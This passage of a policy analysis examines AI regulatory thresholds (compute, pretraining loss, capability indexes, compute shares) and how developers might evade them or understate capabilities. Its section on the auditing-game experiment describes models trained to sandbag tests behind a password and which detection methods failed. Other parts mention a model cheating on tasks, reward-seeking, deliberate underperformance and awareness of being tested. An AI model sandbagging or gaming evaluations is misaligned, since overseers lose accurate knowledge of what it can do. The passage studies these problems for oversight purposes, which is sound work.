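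OpenAI also moved to a smaller training run when no law with a 10^26 threshold was in force. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. It gave two commercial reasons: OpenAI could improve a smaller model faster and more cheaply through reinforcement learning, and it was under pressure to release a product.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that the big companies were using a lot of compute to test which training methods work best before committing to an expensive run. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, was pretrained on more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. So developers had good reasons to hold off on very large runs regardless of the law.

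Some developer may still have trimmed a training run to stay under a threshold. To find out, researchers would need exact figures for every large run, including those of unreleased models, because outsiders' estimates are too rough. Nesov had estimated that the Opus 4 series used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP but, after McCandlish's post, now guesses that its later versions used less than 10^26. A threefold error would hide any cluster of runs within a few percent of the threshold.

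With exact figures for training compute, even a small cluster of models just below 10^26 FLOP could be informative. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, found that models ten times as large have together received roughly ten times as much compute, so there are about as many models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP as in the next factor of ten. They also expect about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. If those models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, fewer than one a year would land between 9 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP on average, and three or more would land there by chance in only about 3% of years. A band starting at 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP would contain four or more by chance about one year in eight.

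Researchers could also check when the runs took place. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so avoidance should produce a cluster just below its threshold after that date but not before. They could also look for clusters at amounts that no law uses, such as 5 × 10^25, as Ewens and colleagues did to check their results on stock market values. Planning documents would be better evidence, because a single case could show avoidance without statistics, for example if engineers had planned a run of 1.2 × 10^26 and managers cut it to 9.8 × 10^25 on legal advice.

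### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover many more models. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many. They projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year and assumed that developers would use 30 to 40% of it to train models for release. They then divided that share among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

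| Threshold | Models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecast for 10^26 may now be too high, because it assumes that the largest runs keep growing with the total supply of compute. If leading developers can stay at the frontier with less compute, fewer models will cross the threshold, and the ones it misses will be more capable than intended. The forecast is also not a direct count of the models the law covers. Kumar and Manning note that their figures include models sold only in places such as China and leave out adapted versions that could bring their own legal duties.

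David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover small firms. Reaching that threshold costs much less than it once did. Nvidia's H100 chip is rated at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at a rental price of $2 an hour, which is less than many start-ups have raised.

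But the objection is weaker if the revenue test stays. Anthropic's request concerns large developers, and even if legislators lowered the threshold for everyone, a start-up with revenue below $500 million would be exempt from the heavier duties and the fines.

A lower threshold would also go out of date. If better algorithms are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months, as in the estimates cited earlier, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset about two and a half years of algorithmic progress. By then, a developer could use 10^25 FLOP to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

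Legislators could tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute would apply to a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. Such a rule would keep the regulator's workload steady, and a developer could not easily aim just below a threshold that depends on what its rivals do. But it would be unfair to a company that wants to comply, which may not know whether its run counts until others announce theirs. It would also stop covering older kinds of model as the largest runs grew, even if those models were still dangerous.

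### Pretraining loss

All these thresholds measure what goes into a model. Late in 2026, the leading companies began to discuss limits on what comes out. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen before. For each token in the text, the developer notes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then

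loss = average of −ln(probability)

perplexity = e^loss

Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one-half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens every time.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own unpublished code, and Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when that loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central proposal, under which developers would agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. They would then agree on the next limit. The milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read a model's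 written reasoning for signs of trouble.

A limit of 0.70 on pretraining loss would soon constrain OpenAI. Cotra and Denain calculated for the testing organisation METR, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. By November, an unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732, according to 机器之心. At the recent rate, the loss would fall the remaining 0.032 in about two and a half months.

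Loss is attractive as a trigger because it sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't top out as a test does when models start getting every question right. It can also warn of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. And developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, when they could still stop.

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss doesn't capture anything that reinforcement learning adds. The figures below, reported by 机器之心, compare loss with a capability score from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text, so the loss figures are comparable only within each company.

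| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI from building GPT-4.5 but allowed it to build o3, which scores 12 points higher. The relationship between loss and capability scores has remained unstable since. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that progress in capability scores has not sped up as much as progress in loss in 2026, and that researchers disagree on why.

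Kaplan also objects that a developer can make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Ordinary choices about the training objective, schedule or data format can raise the measured loss without weakening the finished product, so the developer doesn't have to lie. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a developer loses no sales by reporting a high one, just as it would lose none by reporting a weak score on a biology test.

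A limit on loss could also lead developers to use smaller pretrained models with much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan argues would be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to seek reward by any means that works, and a mistake in one of the thousands of training exercises can make it misbehave. Anthropic ran automated tests for misbehaviour on four models that had received the same later training. The average score, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

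Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Four models from one company don't establish much, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved better. Some evidence also supports OpenAI's side of the argument. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less to monitor. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models can improve at the same rate. That may be true, but it depends on developers keeping their monitors up to date.

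To compare companies by loss, OpenAI would also have to account for differences in how developers divide text into tokens. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 130, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.65. Dividing the total by the number of characters would fix this, though the companies would still need a shared set of text that none of them had trained on.

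Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, makes both criticisms but still wants every developer to publish its loss, because the trend within one company is informative even when comparisons between companies are not. Mowshowitz also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who calls perplexity a natural measure to build limits around. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so Kaplan's examples count more against using loss as the only trigger than against what OpenAI suggested.

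### Capability indexes

Anthropic prefers to measure the finished model. It would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether a model can escape monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A capability index would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. Kaplan also argues that an index is harder to game, because a developer can lower a model's score only by making the product worse, which customers will notice, or by misreporting the result, which auditors can catch.

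That argument works for models on sale but less well for internal models, which have no customers to disappoint. Anthropic's strongest unreleased model scored 186.3 in November, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best it had released. A limit based only on public scores would have missed the difference. A developer could also put little effort into the tests, or the model itself might deliberately underperform, and a single overall score wouldn't reveal either.

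An index also comes late, because a developer can score a model only after building it, and by then the model may already be helping with research. Anthropic suggests pausing for some days after training so that evaluators can test the model before anyone uses it to develop more AI.

The scores are also inexact. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1-mini a score of 136.6, with a 90% range from 133.0 to 138.0. The best score has lately been rising by about 14 points a year, so that range covers more than four months of progress. On Epoch AI's own index, o3 scores 147.1, two points lower than on Anthropic's version. Anthropic also tested Claude models with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with publicly available settings, which would tend to favor Claude. A legal limit would need one set of tests and one way of running them. Regulators would also have to replace the tests as models mastered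 them, without accidentally changing the limit.

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, suggests that developers commit a quarter of their compute to safety when their models reach 205 on Epoch AI's index, and more as capability rises further. This rising scale gives developers less reason to stop just short of each step. But GPT-6 Astra, the strongest public model in October, scored only 169. If scores rise 14 points a year, models would reach 205 more than two and a half years after Astra. ptd describes that level as the point just before AI outperforms the best human experts. Developers give up nothing today by agreeing to the commitment, so they can easily make it now and abandon it later.

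### The share of compute spent on research

Kaplan and McCandlish's figures undermine limits on single training runs, but not every limit on compute. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) therefore propose limiting the share of a company's total compute that goes into making AI more capable.

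Under one scheme, a company logs every job run on its chips, including the hours used, the type of chip, who ran the job and what data went in. It converts the hours to a common unit and sorts the jobs into groups such as serving customers, monitoring for misuse, safety research and capabilities research. It publishes each group's share of its compute about every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks the figures. In one example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and most of the freed compute goes to serving customers.

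This measure covers internal models, experiments and all stages of training, so a developer gains nothing by splitting a large run into smaller ones or moving work from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It also applies continuously, so developers have no single test or launch to prepare for. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly any other limit on AI research would need the same records. For example, if a company promises to delay using a new model internally, someone has to check that it isn't running the model on unmonitored chips.

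A cap on the share does not stop research compute from growing. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this is most likely not enough to prevent disaster and should buy time for a stronger policy. Simple arithmetic also suggests a short delay. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.4. If a company's total compute grew 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Kumar and Manning assumed for the world, its research compute would recover in slightly over a year. Better algorithms would make up for the cut sooner.

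It is harder to define capabilities research. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define the category precisely, but they would include anything that improves capability, even if it also improves safety. A developer under a tight cap would still be tempted to describe borderline projects as safety research, or to use computing that its own log doesn't cover. Dean and Larsen worry most about these two ways of evading the cap because people can use them without consciously lying.

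Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not verify a real slowdown, since companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that extra checks could still limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a developer that reported using 15%, the most the cap allows, might be using 21%. That is two-fifths over the cap but still far below 66%. The 6% figure is a projection, because nobody has yet run such an audit on a company that was trying to evade it.

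Part of the checking would be public. Each report would describe about 30 projects labelled as outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute with that label was really used for capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. If only 2% was, the chance would be 45%. So readers should discover large-scale mislabelling, provided they can recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

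Dean and Larsen would start by making the reports part of the safety framework that SB 53 already requires, then move them into financial filings or a law with serious penalties. They hope executives who are liable for a false statement will investigate their own staff. But SB 53's fines are small, so at first the reports would depend heavily on developers' good faith.

Regulators might also use such records to enforce a minimum amount of compute for safety research, instead of a cap on capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that can take compute for safety research either from customers or from capabilities research. When the probability of catastrophe is 75% with development at full speed, a safety programme that takes all its compute from customers reduces it to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities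 research lowers it by less than one additional percentage point. These percentages depend on assumptions about how much safety research achieves, which nobody knows. If they are roughly right, a required minimum for safety research could do nearly as much as a cap, and developers might resist it less because it wouldn't slow their progress. But they would have the same reason to relabel capabilities work as safety work, so the auditor's job would be no easier.

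## Experiments and cases on understated AI capabilities

A model can score too low on a test of dangerous capabilities because its developer trained it to give wrong answers, because the developer tested it weakly, or because the model held back on its own. A coming restriction gives developers a motive for the first two and has less to do with the third, but an inspector who sees only the score can't tell which of them happened.

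Researchers have built models that fail tests on purpose, and inspectors have struggled to identify them. These experiments show that a dishonest developer could do this, but not that any company has. The real disputes described below are milder and concern how companies interpreted and described uncertain results.

### Models trained to fail tests

In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues gave an early demonstration that language models can adjust their performance to resemble a weaker model's. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) then tested whether inspectors could catch a model that does this. The researchers, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, set up the experiment as a game between two groups of three or four people.

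One group prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the question contained a password. To confirm that it had the ability it was hiding, each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when given the password. The three honest models had to stay within five points of their normal scores, but the group could give them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

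The other group played inspectors and had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. At first they could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but they couldn't train the models. After 160 hours they had classified one of the five models correctly, when random guessing would have averaged 2.5. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged the three that weren't sandbagging.

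The inspectors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, which brought their score to two out of five.

| Method | Access it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts and trying different prompts | Ability to question the model | Missed a sandbagger and made honest models look guilty |
| Probes, which look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity | The model's internals | Pointed to one sandbagger on many tests, but odd habits set off false alarms |
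| Training on correct answers from the same test | Permission to train the model | Restored full performance in every sandbagger, but sometimes raised honest models' scores too |
| Training on other tests, or training the model not to refuse | Permission to train the model | Didn't reliably restore performance or reveal sandbagging |

Reading transcripts and trying prompts had mostly worked in a practice round, when the first group made only a token effort to hide anything. In the real game, the sandbaggers were harder to catch when they had learned to imitate the answers of a genuinely weaker model, presumably because they made the kind of mistakes an inspector expects from a weak model.

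Taylor and colleagues don't offer a detection rate because the experiment used only ten models and one team of inspectors. All the tests had clear right answers, and both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same base model, Meta's Llama 3.3. A model that hid its abilities for its own reasons might be harder to catch, because it could resist the inspectors, or easier, because it might write its plans down. The sandbaggers in the game were instead trained directly to hide their abilities, which is closer to what a malicious developer would do.

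False accusations would be a serious problem even with much better methods. Suppose one model in 20 is sandbagging, and a future test catches 90% of those models but wrongly flags 10% of the other models. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 45 that are sandbagging and 95 that are not, so about two-thirds of the accusations would be false. A regulator could use such a test to decide which developers to investigate, but it would be too unreliable to justify fines.

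Often, though, the regulator only needs to know what a model can do and doesn't have to accuse anyone of sandbagging. It can train the model on a correct example and use the higher score. A single example restored full performance in every sandbagging model, and it is unlikely to teach a model a whole new skill. If an honest model's score also rises, that is a false alarm in a test for sandbagging, but the higher score is probably a more accurate measure of the model's capability.

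This solution needs more access than outside testers usually get. The training examples also have to come from the test itself, because training on other tests didn't work. For a test about biological weapons, someone would have to write a correct answer to a dangerous question and keep it secure.

### Checking the developer's account

Outside testers who can't train a model may still be able to read its reasoning. When the testing organisation METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review what the model wrote while working. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. It also caught many cases of the model cheating on its tasks.

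METR also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers made it more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading.

Reading a model's reasoning works best when the model decides to underperform and writes that decision down. It would probably fail if the developer had trained the model to underperform, because the model would have no decision to write down. The checklist could help there, though only by forcing a developer that wants to hide a capability to lie. A developer can run a weak test without saying anything false, but if it must state in writing that it knows of no better way to get a high score, it has to either test properly or give a false answer that a former employee could expose.

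### Weak testing

Weak testing takes less effort than sabotage and is harder to prove. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of task one time in ten. A tester who allows one attempt per task will report a score of about 10%. A tester who allows 20 independent attempts, and counts the task as solved if any succeeds, will report about 88%, because the chance of failing 20 times in a row is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Both scores are accurate, but the higher one is a better guide to the danger if a criminal could check the answers and keep trying.

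Even testers with no reason to understate a model's abilities can run out of tasks hard enough to find its limits. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a minimal set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR concluded that it couldn't set an upper limit without creating more hard tasks. It still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on earlier trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

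For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days, with access to the model's reasoning. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. If Anthropic had wanted to make the model look weak, such brief outside testing might not have revealed it.

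Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. The report relied partly on a survey of Anthropic staff about how they used the models. METR (2026) criticised the survey, finding that it provided little evidence either way because it had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

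METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and wrote that it would probably have rejected it without that evidence. The missing answer was a small mistake, and METR did not allege that it was deliberate. But the mistake made the risk look lower, and one answer matters in a small survey.

The problem grows as models improve. According to a security blogger's account of the next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Models now do so well on these tests that the results can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Developers then have to rely more on surveys, trends and expert opinion, which leaves them more room to interpret the evidence in their own favor.

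### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the safety plan it applies to its own releases. In the model's system card, the safety report published with it, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level but treated it as High as a precaution because it couldn't rule this out.

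*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to follow this framework, saying it didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before the release. Under California's SB 53, which had taken effect a month earlier, a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own published framework.

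OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. In its view, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy in OpenAI's tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card.

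Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. It also argued that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped the rankings for completing tasks without help. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

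OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability higher than its evidence required, so the dispute is about autonomy. OpenAI admits it has no definitive way to measure autonomy, and it uses "proxy" tests that it believes track it while it develops better ones. It accepted a negative result from these imperfect tests, even though it had assumed the worst when it was uncertain about hacking. On OpenAI's own reading, either assessment could decide whether the extra safeguards were needed.

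OpenAI has a reasonable defence, because it had some evidence that the model lacked autonomy and no comparable evidence that it was harmless in cybersecurity. But the case shows a weakness in any rule with two conditions. If a duty applies only to models that are both dangerous and autonomous, a developer can report the danger accurately and still avoid the duty by using a weak test of autonomy. A developer that also writes and interprets the rule can avoid the duty even without a low test score.

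### How fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains Anthropic's threshold for what its safety policy calls dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. One way to reach it is for models to improve twice as fast as they would have without much help from AI. Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect without AI's help and with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much. AI must also be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the speed-up, rather than extra staff or computing power, and further acceleration must look likely if the trend continues.

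In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was slightly below a twofold speedup. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the overall speedup was more than twofold.

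METR read the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

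The public statement was therefore accurate but left out how narrow the margin was. A difference of 0.03 is far too small to measure. METR's later study of Anthropic's progress up to October estimated a speed-up of 1.9 in its main benchmark analysis, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The evidence could not settle whether the company was below its threshold, although "less than a factor of 2" sounds like a finding that it was.

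The answer also depends heavily on whether the developer reports the speed-up in methods or in overall progress. Models improve because developers use more computing power and find better methods. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that if each normally accounts for half of progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If methods normally account for two-thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast.

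Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so working faster has a limited effect on progress. In Cotra's simple model, their labour has to speed up by the square of the improvement in methods. Cotra allows a wide range of two to three times for methods, which means four to nine times for labour. In informal polls on the company's chat system, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times. A company in this position could truthfully say that it is working twelve times faster or that it is progressing twice as fast.

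Estimates of AI progress can also be too low when they rely only on released models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a single jump less plausible. A developer that publishes test results only for the models it sells may therefore understate its pace without misreporting anything.

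### Anthropic's redactions

METR's wider study ran from August to October 2026, and Anthropic gave METR interviews with staff, internal training data and scores for unreleased models. METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models, and Anthropic didn't offer them. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase.

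Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR kept control of its conclusions and had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

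Sam McCandlish, who is in charge of Anthropic's safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to tell exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR didn't endorse this reasoning and, according to Brinsa, complained that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

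McCandlish's argument is plausible. If Anthropic has found a faster way to do research, publishing the details would help its competitors, and a closer race could make everyone less careful. But a company with something to hide could make the same argument, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference unless a regulator saw the full evidence in confidence.

This is hard to call sandbagging, because Anthropic gave METR the private figures that contradicted the tone of its public report, then let METR publish the criticism. A company determined to look slow wouldn't have invited METR in. Still, the public learned about the discrepancy only because an outside group had read the private version. That happened nearly three months after the report came out, which is a long time if models really are improving twice as fast as before.

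### Anthropic says it has met its threshold

By the time METR published its review, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compares three versions of Anthropic's prospectus. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold.

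On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and "what we expect from future models". It said the decision did not rest on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it didn't believe that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy applies when the company either observes or expects a doubling.

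In this case, Anthropic did the opposite of understating its capabilities. If it had wanted to delay, it could have waited for another few months of data. Its policy also left plenty of room for argument. For example, Anthropic could have questioned the baseline or attributed more of the speed-up to hiring, which one researcher had told METR was probably the biggest factor. Basing a threshold on expectations also helps a company avoid acting late, because benchmark results show how fast research was going when developers built the models.

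But outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic hasn't disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen. We also don't know how much outside pressure mattered. METR's review had just appeared, and Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the study, had publicly concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the line.

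Declaring the threshold met didn't commit Anthropic to slowing down. Under its policy, the company plans to record critical development work, use AI to watch for security threats from staff and models, and test its safeguards more thoroughly. It lists stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following them alone. The planned measures may be expensive, but they cost much less than a pause.

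### When a high score pays

OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex by advertising coding scores markedly higher than those of its earlier models and of models from competitors such as Anthropic. According to Nolan, the company was trying to regain its lead in AI coding. Finding a weakness in software takes many of the same skills as writing software, so OpenAI would have found it hard to market the model as the best available at coding while telling regulators that it was poor at hacking.

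Customers don't provide the same check on biology, because a developer could run a weak test of weapons knowledge without losing many sales. Yet OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High risk in biology too, as it had other recent models, possibly because it had already built the safeguards for those models and could reuse them at little expense. A better test would be a result that required a company to do something new and expensive.

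Investors have their own reasons to like high scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the first version of the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. An investor who believes this would welcome faster research. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, makes the same point about the November revision, but adds that acceleration could bring new safety constraints and affect how quickly the company can sell its products.

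Anthropic also had a political reason to report fast progress. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged AI companies to slow down, warning that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of developing their successors. Evidence for his warning supports the case for rules that would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

These rewards can outweigh the fear that a high score will lead to tighter limits (the ratchet effect), as long as those limits are mild. In the earlier example, a weak score cost $50 million in sales, so understating capabilities paid only if a high score had more than a 25% chance of leading to a limit costing $200 million. If the limit were a forced pause costing $2 billion, a chance above 2.5% would be enough. OpenAI and Anthropic made their admissions when the likely consequences were closer to the milder limit, so we can't assume they would be as open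 if the same result stopped them from training their next model.

The penalty a developer risks for misleading people also depends on whom it misleads. SB 53's fines are small, but investors who buy shares based on a misleading prospectus can sue for their losses, and Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic used its prospectus to announce that it had met its threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Dean and Larsen propose putting developers' compute reports into financial filings, which would create the same legal risk, but only for companies that sell shares to the public.

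## Early release, secrecy and relocation by AI companies

Few of the known cases show that an AI company was responding to a restriction. Showing this requires evidence that competition doesn't explain, such as a filing timed to a legal deadline or a product missing from only one market.

### The EU deadline of August 2025

The EU AI Act gave developers a reason to release general-purpose models before 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while the Act's duties applied immediately to models released from that date. The EU kept the 2027 deadline when it changed other parts of the Act's timetable in July 2026, as the current text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows.

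OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The model would have qualified for the extra time if it had launched a week earlier, and a company keen to get that time would hardly have missed the deadline by less than a week. A law firm's newsletter, MBHB's *AI News Roundup* (2025), lists new open-source models from OpenAI at about the same time. Google's Gemini 3 followed in November and Mistral's 3 series in December, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). A full test would count every release on either side of the deadline and compare the pattern with other summers.

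The exemption also helped developers less than it appears. In its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission expected developers of new models to work informally with its staff for the first year, and it couldn't fine anyone until August 2026. Releasing a model in time therefore spared a developer only one year of enforceable duties, from August 2026 to August 2027. By then OpenAI had moved on to GPT-5.6, and extra time for an old model helps little when developers replace their best models every few months.

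Another company also can't take over an exempt model and keep the exemption. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that the rules seem to apply to anyone who significantly changes an older model after the deadline, at least for the changes. Because the exemption also expires, it works like a delayed look-back, which should weaken the incentive to rush, according to the theory. We can't tell from this case how developers would behave if a strict limit permanently exempted existing models.

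California's SB 53 created a similar but weaker incentive. It requires a report only when a developer releases a model, so models already out in January 2026 needed none. Gemini 3 came out shortly before then, but Google published a model card (a short technical report) with it anyway.

### Filings just before enforcement

Since August 2025, developers have had to publish a summary of the data used to train each new model they offer in the EU. In December 2025, Open Future found no meaningful summaries for the prominent models released since the rule took effect. OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions.

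OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is marked as the first version and dated 29 July 2026, four days before the Commission gained the power to fine companies for not having such a summary. OpenAI's first summary for the older GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July. Competition doesn't explain why OpenAI would publish both summaries just before it could be fined.

On 7 August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported many new summaries from other developers. It graded most of them C for transparency and rated their usefulness even lower. The blogger Maynard thinks companies without a summary are mostly relying on the 2027 date. That doesn't explain the 20 missing summaries, because the lab left exempt models out of its count.

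This is the clearest recorded case of AI companies responding to a regulator's ability to enforce a rule. They produced little for a year when they had only a legal duty, then produced documents as fines approached, though most were poor. OpenAI complied late, which is a different problem from secrecy.

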